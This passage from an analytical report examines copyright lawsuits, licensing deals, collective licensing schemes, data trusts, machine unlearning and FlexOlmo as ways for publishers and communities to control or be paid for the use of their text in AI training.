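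Copyright owners still see the ruling as a warning to the makers of chatbots, as in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Part of the reasoning applies to chatbots, because the court judged the training by the product it led to. If a chatbot answers the questions that readers used to take to a newspaper, the newspaper can describe the chatbot as the court described ROSS. But ROSS did one thing, which Westlaw also did, whereas a chatbot also writes code and translates letters. A judge would have to decide which of those uses to compare with the newspaper's. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) criticizes the ruling on another ground, the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording if there are only a few ways to state an idea.

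Thomson Reuters is unusual among these owners because it refused to sell. It wanted to keep its text out of a rival's model, and it had trained its own AI search function on the same headnotes. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), ROSS shut down its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, so Thomson Reuters got what it wanted long before it won in the appeals court. A small newspaper could not count on the same result against OpenAI or Google because they, unlike a start-up, can afford years of litigation.

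### The cases against OpenAI and Microsoft

The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 the courts combined a dozen such cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide on fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, including film-makers, librarians, economists and investors. He had not ruled by mid-November.

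OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from articles and don't reproduce them. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the US government supports OpenAI on fair use. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the news publishers' main reply is that training and retrieval both serve the articles' original purpose of bringing news to readers. The publishers also deny that leaving a page open to crawlers gave anyone an implied licence. They argue that copyright isn't an opt-out system and that, in any case, they objected through their terms of use and by blocking bots.

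One of the publishers' arguments could hurt them commercially. They say the defendants had no justification for copying news, because the defendants' own experts admit that the models didn't need it to generalise. That may help in court, since unnecessary copying is harder to excuse. But if a model can do without news, its developer can also turn down a publisher that asks for a high price or awkward conditions.

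The possible damages still give OpenAI a strong reason to settle. The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works, and US law sets a normal minimum of $750 in damages for each infringed work whose owner registered it in time. If all of them qualified, the minimum would be $8.1 billion. The publishers want the court to count each article separately, but US law treats the parts of a compilation as one work. If a whole newspaper issue counts as one work, the total could fall by a factor of fifty or more.

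Stein may rule differently on training and retrieval. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief supporting neither side. It agrees that training the models was probably fair use, but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. Under such a ruling, publishers could sell licences for retrieval but would have no right to keep their text out of a training corpus.

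Publishers keep filing new suits against AI companies. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) lists recent ones against OpenAI by the *Seattle Times*, *Newsday*, the how-to site wikiHow, the Argentinian publisher Perfil and the owner of *USA Today*. More than 30 local newspaper owners, with 400 titles between them, are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Canadian publishers are suing Anthropic, and CNN is suing Perplexity, an AI search company.

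Two of the newer disputes are about how AI companies get text rather than how they use it. News Corp accuses Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine, of scraping its articles and selling them to AI companies. Reddit accuses Perplexity of using outside scrapers to get around its access controls, and a judge has found the claim plausible enough to go ahead. Such claims might succeed even if training itself is fair use. If they do, they could make developers warier of buying scraped text, which opt-out signals don't prevent.

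### The Anthropic settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over its pirated library, with damages of up to $150,000 per work if a jury found the infringement wilful. The company settled for $1.5 billion before the trial began. A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that she rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large.

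Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports a payment of about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of the books. Dividing the $1.5 billion fund by the number of books gives roughly $3,110, so the reported figure is an average before lawyers' fees. Many authors also share the money with their publisher, by default evenly for trade books.

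The settlement covers only about 7% of the pirated copies. Many of the rest were duplicates, but it also leaves out books whose owners hadn't registered the copyright with the US Copyright Office in time. Large American publishers register routinely, while foreign and self-published authors do so much less often. Those who didn't register in time get nothing from the fund, even if Anthropic downloaded their books from the same pirate site as the books it covers.

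Anthropic paid to settle claims about how it had acquired the books, because Alsup had already ruled that training on them was fair use. The agreement requires the company to destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies it made from them, unless it has to keep them as evidence. It doesn't require Anthropic to retrain, change or withdraw any model. It settles claims only for conduct up to 25 August 2025, doesn't settle claims about Claude's output, and gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

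Suppose a novelist objects to Claude learning from her book. The settlement pays her perhaps $1,500 and Anthropic deletes its file of the book, but whatever the models learned from it stays in their weights. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could then buy a second-hand copy for a few dollars, scan it and train the next model on it without asking her. The settlement makes piracy very expensive, so developers will probably source their books more carefully, but it gives authors no way to refuse to have their books used for training.

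### What the licences allow

A licence could in principle do much more than a settlement, because the parties can write into it whatever they agree on. But hardly any of the contracts are public, so outsiders know about them mostly from press releases, earnings calls and leaks.

Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reported on 30 November that Condé Nast, which publishes *Vogue* and the *New Yorker*, had signed a multi-year licence with Meta. The deal became public because Condé Nast's departing chief executive mentioned it at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people. Meta had signed seven other publishers in December 2025, including CNN, Fox News, *USA Today* and the large American magazine company People Inc. Davies writes that those deals incorporate the publishers' content into Meta's Llama model, which could mean training, retrieval or both.

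Some terms of these and other licences have come out:

| Licence | What the AI company may do | Length | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins and an unnamed company, 2024 | Train on selected books | Three years | $5,000 per book, half of it to the author |
| AFP and Mistral, January 2025 | Retrieve stories to answer questions, but not train on them | Several years | Not public |
| *New York Times* and Amazon, May 2025 | Train, and show summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa | Several years | $20 million to $25 million a year |
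| People Inc. and Meta, December 2025 | Use with "all-you-can-eat" access | Several years | A flat fee, amount not public |
| News Corp and Meta, March 2026 | Use content in Meta's AI products | Three years | Up to $50 million a year |
| Condé Nast and Meta, 2026 | Not public | Several years | Not public |

The most important term in a licence is whether it covers training or retrieval, and announcements are often vague about this. The French news agency AFP's deal with Mistral is clear. Mistral's chatbot can look up AFP's new stories and its text archive back to 1983, but Mistral may not train on them. The companies compared the arrangement to a module that Mistral can unplug when the contract ends.

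When HarperCollins's three-year licence ends, the AI company presumably loses the right to train new models on the books but keeps the models it has already trained. No publisher seems to have announced a clause that requires a developer to delete or retrain a model when a licence ends. A three-year term therefore limits a developer much less in training than in retrieval, where access to the text can be cut off.

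Some contracts cover deletion of the text itself. Reddit says in its lawsuit against Anthropic that its licensed partners connect to a system that notifies them when users delete posts, so that they can delete their copies too. This gives Reddit users a little control over stored copies of their posts, although they are not parties to the contracts.

Archives and new articles also have different uses. A developer that wants training data gets most of it from the archive, much of which it may already have from earlier crawls. A chatbot that answers questions about the news needs a continuing supply of new articles. Davies points out that Meta is launching its assistant Muse in one country after another, and that users in each will ask it about local news, sport and politics.

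Attribution also mostly depends on retrieval. A chatbot that has just fetched an article can name the newspaper and link to it. When it answers from its training, it usually can't identify which of billions of documents the answer came from, so a promise to credit sources would be hard to keep.

Prices seem to depend on bargaining position at least as much as on the amount of text. Tobitt cites reports that OpenAI's deal with the publisher of the *Times of India*, one of the world's best-selling English-language newspapers, could be worth about $5 million a year, and its deal with the Indian Express Group about $3 million. News Corp's deal with Meta is worth up to about $50 million a year, ten times the *Times of India* figure. The comparison is rough because the buyers differ and the rights may too.

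### No say over the corpus or the model

No known licence gives a publisher a say over how much weight a developer gives its text in the training mix, or how the developer filters it. A hypothetical newspaper might license an archive of two billion tokens for a flat fee. In a corpus like Olmo's, the archive would make up 0.03% of the mix if the developer used it once, and about 0.24% if the developer repeated it seven times, as the Olmo team did with its best web text. The developer could also run the archive through its quality classifier and discard half the articles. The newspaper would receive the same fee in every case and probably wouldn't know which had happened.

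Licences also rarely set terms for a model's behaviour. HarperCollins's licence limits the model to reproducing 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book's text. When Informa sold Microsoft access to content from its academic publisher, Taylor & Francis, in 2024, the deal also limited word-for-word extracts. These clauses protect book sales, but they don't govern the model's output on abortion or immigration, or whether it treats the publisher's reporting as reliable.

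A publisher that wanted more could ask for a minimum number of passes over its archive, a list of the articles the developer filtered out, or a test of the finished model on subjects the publisher covers. It would also need an auditor with access to the corpus. Such clauses may exist in contracts that nobody has leaked, but publishers like to announce their successes, and none has announced one of these. More likely, publishers have not obtained such clauses, because developers treat how they assemble their corpus as a trade secret and publishers would rather have a higher fee.

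### Collective terms and meters

Most outlets are too small to negotiate with Google or OpenAI on their own. In February 2026 the BBC, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Telegraph* and Sky News founded SPUR, the coalition mentioned earlier that objected to the shared robots.txt token. In October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). SPUR doesn't license anything for its members, who still make their own deals. Competition law is probably one reason, since rival publishers that agree on a common price risk being treated as a cartel.

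SPUR writes standards instead. Its first, the Content Telemetry Standard, gives AI companies a common way to record each time they retrieve an article, use it in an answer, cite it or show it to a user, and to send those records to the publisher. The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026) presents this as groundwork for paying publishers for what AI agents use. With such records, a newspaper could show at its next negotiation that a chatbot had drawn on its court reporting 400,000 times in a year. Under a flat-fee deal like People Inc.'s, it would have this number only if the AI company chose to share it.

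But all four recorded events happen when a system answers a question. The standard doesn't count how often a developer trained on an article or how much weight the developer gave it. A developer could also log training by reporting which documents passed its filters and how many times it repeated them, but that would reveal its training mixture.

Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, does cover training. A site adds a line to its robots.txt that points to a machine-readable file of licence terms. The terms can allow free use with attribution, or require a subscription, a fee for each crawl, or a fee each time a model uses the content in an answer. They can differ by use, so a site could allow search for free and charge for training. A non-profit, the RSL Collective, offers to negotiate for everyone who joins and distribute the royalties, much as ASCAP does for American songwriters. A small outlet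 could join without hiring a lawyer.

RSL began in September 2025 with support from Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and other large sites, but no major AI company had agreed to pay. A collective of songwriters can sue a radio station that plays their music without a licence, but the RSL Collective could sue a developer in the United States for unlicensed training only if the courts decide that training isn't fair use. Until then, a crawler can ignore RSL's payment terms as easily as it can ignore a refusal in robots.txt.

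Pay per crawl, which Cloudflare introduced as a trial in July 2025, has more force because Cloudflare sits between the crawler and the site. It works like this:

1. The site's owner sets a price per page, and chooses for each AI crawler whether to let it in free, charge it or block it.
2. A crawler asks for a page. If it has to pay, the server sends back the price with the code 402, "Payment Required", and no article.
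3. The crawler asks again and states that it accepts the price, or it gives up. It can also name the most it will pay in its first request.
4. If the crawler accepts, the server sends the article. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the owner.

Crawlers have to identify themselves with a cryptographic signature, so a scraper can't easily impersonate a paying customer. It can still try to avoid paying by posing as an ordinary reader.

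The developer pays for each copy, regardless of how it uses that copy. A local newspaper with 50,000 articles that charges one cent a page would earn $500 from a complete crawl. Unless the owner's terms forbid it, the developer can then keep the copies, train on them as many times as it likes and reuse them for every later model. Retrieval could earn the newspaper more, because an assistant may fetch the same article thousands of times, although it could also store a copy after its first visit.

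### Who is left out

The money goes to whoever holds the rights, often not the writer. In the United States, an employer owns what its staff journalists write, so the journalists have no claim to licence income unless their union negotiates one. Freelancers own their articles until they sign the rights away, and most standard contracts now include a transfer of rights.

This is partly the result of a case that freelancers won. In *New York Times v Tasini* (2001), the Supreme Court held that publishers had infringed freelancers' copyright by putting their articles into electronic databases without permission. The *Times* responded by removing the affected articles unless the writers gave up their claims. Publishers also routinely took electronic rights in their new contracts, so later freelancers usually signed away the right that *Tasini* had upheld. Writers could easily lose AI rights the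 same way. HarperCollins did better by asking each author for permission and offering half the fee. Taylor & Francis didn't ask, and many of its academic authors learned of the Microsoft deal from the news.

Small outlets have trouble both suing AI developers and selling them licences. An owner can generally claim the statutory minimum of $750 per work only if it registered the work before the infringement began or soon after publication, and few local newspapers registered their web articles. Since 2024 a news site has been able to register a whole month of updates at once, but this doesn't help with articles that a developer copied before then. Joint suits like the one covering 400 local titles spread the legal costs. A developer that has signed a licence with one large publisher in a region may see little reason to negotiate with ten small ones, even if they cover towns that the large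 one ignores.

Platforms sell text that their users wrote without pay. Google agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to its posts, and Reddit's users got no share of the money and no vote on the deal. People who appear in the text, such as the woman on trial or the Māori elders, aren't parties to a licence either. Trustees could perhaps bargain for such groups, but no publisher's licence provides for this.

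### Whether payment builds power or sells it

Payment may give publishers more influence over how AI companies use their text, because every licence is evidence that a market exists, which helps publishers on the fourth factor of fair use. In a brief to Judge Stein, a Hollywood talent agency and a group called the Human Consent Foundation argue that training licences are workable, and the growing list of signed deals makes that easier to believe. Judges may still reject the argument. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees, because a fee is lost only if the developer needed a licence. The trial judge in the ROSS case did count the potential market for training data, so the law is unsettled here too.

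Licences also let publishers choose their customers. The *New York Times* licenses its content to Amazon while suing OpenAI. *USA Today*'s owner has a deal with Meta but is suing OpenAI, and CNN has deals with Meta and Google but is suing Perplexity. A publisher that can refuse one company while another pays it has some power over where its text goes. A lawsuit can also lead to a deal, as when the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement.

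A publisher that signs a licence, however, generally gives up its objection to the use it has licensed, and the income is hard to do without once it's in the budget. People Inc. reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors. If Meta later used its articles in a way it disliked, People Inc. could refuse to renew, but it would have to explain the lost revenue to its shareholders. Publishers also have less advertising income to fall back on, because Google's search referrals to more than 2,500 sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025. Each deal also weakens the publishers that hold out, because a developer that has already signed a dozen large publishers has less need of another.

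Which side is right depends largely on whether the licence covers training or retrieval. Under a retrieval licence, the chatbot needs new articles every day, and a publisher that stops supplying them can make it worse within hours. The publisher therefore has leverage at each renewal, and it can use usage records to support its case. Under a training licence, the publisher has most of its leverage before it signs, because the developer can keep the trained model afterwards. A publisher that wants a say in how the developer uses its archive needs to get that into the first contract.

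## Data trusts and other bodies that hold data for a group

A large publisher can bargain with an AI company because it controls hundreds of thousands of articles, but a novelist can't do so alone because the company would hardly notice the loss of her books. In a data trust, a proposed remedy, many people pool their rights over data and appoint trustees to bargain for them.

### The parts of a data trust

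The trust is an old device of English law. A crusader leaving home could transfer his land to a friend who promised to look after it for him, and from the 14th century a separate court enforced such promises. In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), Delacroix and Lawrence proposed using trusts for personal data.

Settlors place rights in a trust, and trustees manage those rights for the beneficiaries. In a data trust, the settlors would usually also be the beneficiaries.

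A data trust holds rights over data rather than the data themselves. Lawyers who reported to the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, concluded that nobody can hold data in trust because data aren't property. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that trustees routinely hold bank accounts, which are only rights to payment from a bank. Trustees could similarly hold people's rights to see, move or erase their data, while the data stay on a company's servers.

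Trustees owe the beneficiaries undivided loyalty. They may take a salary, but they may not otherwise profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the beneficiaries'. If a beneficiary sues, the trustees have to show that they acted properly, and a court can enforce the trust against them. Delacroix and Lawrence reject a rival proposal by Jack Balkin, an American law professor, to make the companies that collect data owe duties of loyalty to their users. They argue that a company can't give its users undivided loyalty while it also has to make money from their data for its shareholders.

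Each trust has written terms that limit what its trustees may agree to. One trust might give medical researchers free access, another might seek the highest price, and a third might refuse nearly everyone. Delacroix and Lawrence want people to be able to choose among many trusts and to switch when they change their minds.

In 2019, EU law let people authorise a non-profit to complain to a regulator or go to court for them, but not to exercise their rights of access, portability and erasure, as a data trust would. Delacroix and Lawrence wanted legislators to change that. Authors can already transfer copyright, so novelists could set up a trust without any new law, but people whom newspapers have written about probably couldn't. A trust also can't hold a right that nobody has, such as copyright in a story that a tribe has passed down for two hundred years.

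### Cooperatives, collecting societies and commons

ODI's *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people* notes that people occasionally use one term for different kinds of body. A 2017 report on the British AI industry, for instance, used "data trust" for a set of standard terms under which organisations share data, with no need for trustees in the legal sense. The main kinds differ in who decides and what members can do about a bad decision:

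| Body | What it manages | Who answers a developer's request | What members can do if they object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Members' rights over data | Trustees, within the trust's terms | Ask a court to enforce the trust |
| Data cooperative | Data or rights that members have pooled | The members, or a board they elect | Vote for a different policy or board |
| Collecting society | Copyright in members' works | The society, often at standard rates | Use its membership rules, or leave |
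| Data commons | A shared collection | Whoever the community's rules appoint | Depends on those rules |

These forms can overlap. A trust whose terms required the trustees to consult members on every decision would work much like a cooperative, but its trustees would have stricter duties than the people who run a cooperative.

Collecting societies have had the most success in court so far, since GEMA has won rulings against both OpenAI and Suno. But they exist mainly to sell licences and distribute royalties. If a songwriter doesn't want any AI company to use her songs at any price, the other members may still prefer to sell licences.

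*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a much larger, national trust run for the public. It would scrape the internet, license the data to commercial developers for a share of their revenue, and put the money into funds for artists and others who lose work to AI. It could also require audits of the models. Such a trust would have far more bargaining power than a voluntary one, provided the state could stop developers from scraping the web themselves. However, it would represent the public as a whole, so a writer who objected to AI training would have only a small say in it.

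### What happens when a developer asks

Suppose 3,000 speakers of a small language place the copyright in their stories, letters and transcribed recordings in a trust. The collection contains 30 million tokens, none of which are online, and a developer wants to train on it.

In its application, the developer describes the model, who will use it and whether the public will be able to download it. The trustees compare this with the trust's terms. If the terms allow only educational uses, the trustees turn down an advertising company without further discussion. If the terms don't cover the case, careful trustees would ask the members.

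The trustees then set conditions, which could include payment and also things that publishers don't seem to get, such as a minimum number of passes over the text or a test of the finished model by native speakers. Their success depends on how much the developer wants the collection. Used once, the collection would make up about 0.0005% of a pretraining mix like Olmo's, and 0.03% of a later stage of 100 billion tokens. A company building a general chatbot can easily do without it, but one that wants to serve speakers of this language may find little other good text.

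The simplest way to give access is to send the developer a copy, but after that the trustees have to rely on the contract. They could instead keep the text on their own server and have the developer train there. That might work for a small model or an add-on to a larger one, but no community trust is likely to own enough chips to train a frontier model.

The trustees need to see the developer's training records to audit its work. Testing the model from outside isn't enough, because a model that can't recite a letter may still have been trained on it. Chan and colleagues want their national trust to verify that a developer trained only on the trust's data, which is harder and would require auditors to examine the whole corpus.

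If a member leaves or the developer breaks the terms, the trustees can end the licence, demand that the developer delete its copies of the text, and forbid it to use the text in its next model. But they have no dependable way to remove the text's influence from a model the developer has already trained.

### Public copies, low membership and disagreement

The 3,000 speakers had an advantage because their text wasn't online. Most people's writing already is, often in several places, and a developer that has a copy from Common Crawl needs the trust's permission only if the law requires it. Japanese law usually doesn't, and in the United States it depends on how the courts rule on fair use. A trust for forum posts would therefore have much less power than one for unpublished letters.

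Few people may join a data trust. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which some large organisations reported that no one had ever asked to see their own data, although people had had the right to do so for more than fifteen years. They worry that trusts would mostly help people who already understand the risks. As a remedy, they consider assigning everyone to a publicly funded default trust, much as some countries enrol workers in a pension, with frequent reminders that they can leave or switch. They are right to urge caution about this. Trustees would be speaking for people who may never have heard of them, which is the same problem that Shoptet's default opt-out raises.

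Members also disagree. In a study of African groups that work on language technology, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describe communities with distinct and often conflicting interests. Delacroix and Lawrence would let people who disagree join different trusts, which works for a person's shopping records but less well for a language. If half of the 3,000 speakers move to a trust that welcomes AI companies, a developer can learn the language from their text, and the other half's refusal has very little effect. Some text also belongs to several people, such as a conversation between two members who have joined different trusts.

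### Mozilla's platform and two African licences

Mozilla Data Collective, a platform on which organisations share datasets on their own terms, has put some of these steps into practice. It opened in November 2025 with more than 30,000 hours of speech that Mozilla had collected from over a million people, according to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025). By May 2026 it had more than 190 organisations and 600 datasets in over 300 languages, including Romansh newspapers and oral histories from Cameroon. The Mozilla Foundation has committed up to $10 million to the platform, which is now a separate British company (Mozilla Foundation, 2026).

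Owners can require anyone who wants their data to apply and explain how they will use it. They can also set a price and keep all of it, while the buyer pays the platform a further 5%. Pangeanic, a company that sells data on the platform, says paid datasets started on 30 July 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the platform reviews every organisation and dataset, and rejects copyrighted material if the uploader relies on fair use instead of holding the rights.

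Mozilla Data Collective supports data trusts but isn't one. Its *Terms of Service* (2025), written before it became a separate company, make the licence a contract between the dataset's owner and the user. Mozilla is only a service provider and has no duty to monitor disputes between them. The members are organisations, so someone who recorded her voice for one of them still has to rely on that organisation to act in her interest. A user whose access ends generally has to delete the dataset, but the terms don't cover models already trained on it.

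Two African licences are meant to make rich users give something back. Their drafters reason, as Te Hiku did for its Kaitiakitanga licence, that unrestricted sharing mostly helps the companies with the most computers and engineers. Okorie and Omino (2025) explain one of the two, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which they designed with colleagues, in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*. The licence lets users in developing countries share and adapt a dataset if they credit its makers and release their own versions on the same terms. Users in countries that the World Bank classifies as high-income must first provide a benefit that the dataset's owner chooses, such as money, computing power or training for local researchers.

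By April 2026 only one dataset used the licence, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. The people who made the recordings chose the licence after a series of workshops. In *An experiment in equitable data licensing*, Tarkowski (2026) welcomes the experiment but doubts that a community could enforce the benefit-sharing terms against a company that ignored them. He also points out that Chinese AI companies get the lighter terms, because China counts as a developing country under the licence.

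Lelapa AI, a South African company, avoided that problem in its Esethu licence by treating African companies differently from others. Research use is free, and commercial users need a separate agreement, which is free for African companies (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025, *The Esethu Framework*). A company qualifies as African if it is registered and has its headquarters in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. All proceeds must go into making more data in isiXhosa or other African languages.

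The first dataset contains 10 hours of isiXhosa, read aloud by eight paid speakers. Training on it cut an existing speech recogniser's word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%, although the test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset to 893 hours within a year. This looks far too optimistic. They assume monthly revenue that starts at 1% of the dataset's original cost and grows by 20% a quarter. On those assumptions, a year's income would be about 16% of the original cost, enough for less than two more hours at the same cost per hour.

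None of these accounts names a frontier developer as a user or reports one training under a data trust. Mozilla mentions "AI Unicorns across the UK and Europe" (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) but doesn't name them. The largest developers may see no need for such arrangements while they can get most of their text elsewhere.

### Removing data after training

A trust could promise its members much more if developers could delete particular text from a finished model. Research on this is called machine unlearning, and it usually aims for a model that behaves as if it had been trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Retraining from scratch achieves this exactly, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls it prohibitively expensive for large models. The paper also covers an older method, in which the developer splits the data into parts before training so that a deletion affects only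 one of them. This doesn't help with a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

Researchers therefore try to adjust the finished model. A common method reverses training on the unwanted text, changing the weights step by step so that the model gets worse at predicting it. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows why this method is unreliable when developers train in stages, as nearly all do.

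They consider two simple linear models that learn from the same two datasets in opposite orders. The models end up with slightly different weights. Write Δ₀ for that difference, and Δₜ for the difference after t steps of the same unlearning procedure. Then

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged, and M depends on the unwanted data and the step size. Each step stretches the part of the difference that lies in the directions the unwanted data affect. The squared gap between the two models' predictions eventually grows at least as fast as (1 + ρ)²ᵗ, where t is the number of steps and ρ is a positive number that depends on M. If ρ were 0.1, this factor would reach almost 14,000 after 50 steps. Both models should match the same retrained model, but they can't if they keep moving apart, so the procedure fails for at least one.

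The proof covers only linear models, so Yu and colleagues also tested language models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained copies of each model on the same four datasets, changing only the position of the dataset to be forgotten, and then applied three unlearning methods. The effect of unlearning on the models' accuracy at school mathematics differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. Models generally forgot most slowly when they had learned the unwanted data last. The results don't rule out methods that also use the data the developer wants to keep, or that prepare for deletion before training. They also come from later training stages, not pretraining.

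Deleted information also often comes back. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes an attack that recovered 54% of supposedly deleted knowledge by adding specially chosen text to the prompts. Further training on harmless related material can also restore it. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recovering such information from the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, without any further training. According to *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), current methods either leave the knowledge recoverable or badly damage the model's general performance.

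Some of this evidence may be too pessimistic. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that some tests add so much new information to the model that they may reteach it the forgotten material. They conclude that current tests can both understate and overstate how well unlearning worked. A trustee who had to certify a deletion would therefore still lack a good way to measure it.

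Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of specified data, and use other words for stopping a model from revealing something. If a trust's members mainly fear that a chatbot will recite their letters, suppressing the output may be enough, at least against ordinary users. If they object to the model learning from the letters at all, the trust's contract should require the developer to leave the letters out of the next model it trains from scratch.

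### FlexOlmo

A developer can also plan for withdrawal before training. *FlexOlmo* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a model that keeps what it learns from each data holder in a separate module, called an expert. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built it in these steps:

1. The developer trains an ordinary model on public text and gives each data holder a copy.
2. Each holder adds a new expert beside the public one and trains it on its own data. The public part stays frozen, so all the experts learn to work with the same partner.
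3. The holders send back their trained experts and keep their text.
4. The developer combines the experts in one model. A component called a router chooses which of them process each token.
5. To withdraw a holder's data, the developer removes that holder's expert and its entry in the router.

In each layer of the model, the output for a token x is

y = Σ pᵢ(x) Mᵢ(x)

where Mᵢ is expert i, pᵢ is the weight the router gives it, and the sum runs over the experts that the router has chosen. If only Mᵢ and its router entry have learned from a holder's data, removing both removes the data's influence completely. No unlearning is necessary.

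Shi and colleagues trained the public model on a trillion tokens and added seven experts, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for the combined model. The best earlier method of merging separately trained models reached 47.6. When they switched off the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

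The scores also suggest how much bargaining power each holder would have. On mathematics, the public model scored 8.2 and the combined model 48.5, so the owner of the mathematical text could greatly lower the combined model's score by leaving. On news writing, the scores were 76.0 and 80.7. A news publisher that threatened to switch off its expert would have much less bargaining power, at least judging by this test, which didn't measure whether the model knew the latest news.

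Keeping the data apart has drawbacks. In a smaller experiment with three added experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a model trained on all the same data together averaged 51.5 but took about twice as much computing to train. A version of FlexOlmo with three experts also needed 2.5 times as much computing as an ordinary model for each answer.

The experiment was partly a simulation, because the institute held all seven datasets itself and no outside holders took part. Real holders would need a lot of text and money. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens, counting repeats, while the trust for the 3,000 speakers has 30 million tokens, so it would have to join with others or train a much smaller module.

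Sending an expert instead of the text doesn't keep the text entirely secret either. Shi and colleagues gave the model the opening words of 10,000 mathematical documents and extracted 0.7% of the documents almost word for word. The rate was 1.6% for a model trained only on the mathematics and 0.1% for one that had never seen it. They advise holders of private data to use differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much a model can reveal about any one record.

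Whoever runs the model also controls whether an expert is switched off. If the developer lets people download the weights, as the Allen Institute does, a data holder can't make everyone who has downloaded them remove its expert. A trust could try to keep its expert on its own server, but the model would have to contact that server at many layers for every token, which would probably make it far too slow. The trustees would therefore need a developer that keeps the weights to itself and a contract that obliges the developer to switch the expert off when they ask.

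Switching off an expert withdraws everything the holder contributed. If one of the 3,000 speakers leaves, the trust has to retrain its expert without her text, which is much cheaper than retraining the whole model but still costs money each time. Retraining the expert also doesn't affect copies of her text in the public part of the model.

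## Whether control over data changes a model's values

A novelist who only wants to keep her book out of the next model has succeeded once the developer leaves it out. Many people who want control over training data hope for more than that. They want the finished model to speak their language properly, describe their history differently or behave better in general. For them, control over text is useful only if it changes the model's values, and that takes four things:

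1. The outsider's control reaches the copy of the text that the developer uses.
2. Similar text doesn't replace what the outsider withdrew.
3. The changed corpus changes how the model behaves.
4. The change survives post-training.

Someone who adds text needs much the same, except that the danger is dilution rather than replacement.

### Copies and substitutes

A refusal in robots.txt often doesn't cover copies in old crawls, archives and reposts. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much text can spread through such copies. The researchers collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department, and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for long passages shared with these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX,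 an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, 41 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia supplies. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site.

The Chinese state wants its text to spread, so this is an extreme case. But a developer who blocked official sites to remove the material would still leave most of it in the training data.

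The state-coordinated articles are probably in the training data of closed models too. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of phrases typical of the articles, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly.

Refusals do affect new crawls, however. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a pair of large corpora filtered from Common Crawl, for state media, in which they include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled outlets. They found that pages from the independent outlets fell several-fold in the English crawls from late 2024, which they attribute to publishers opting out.

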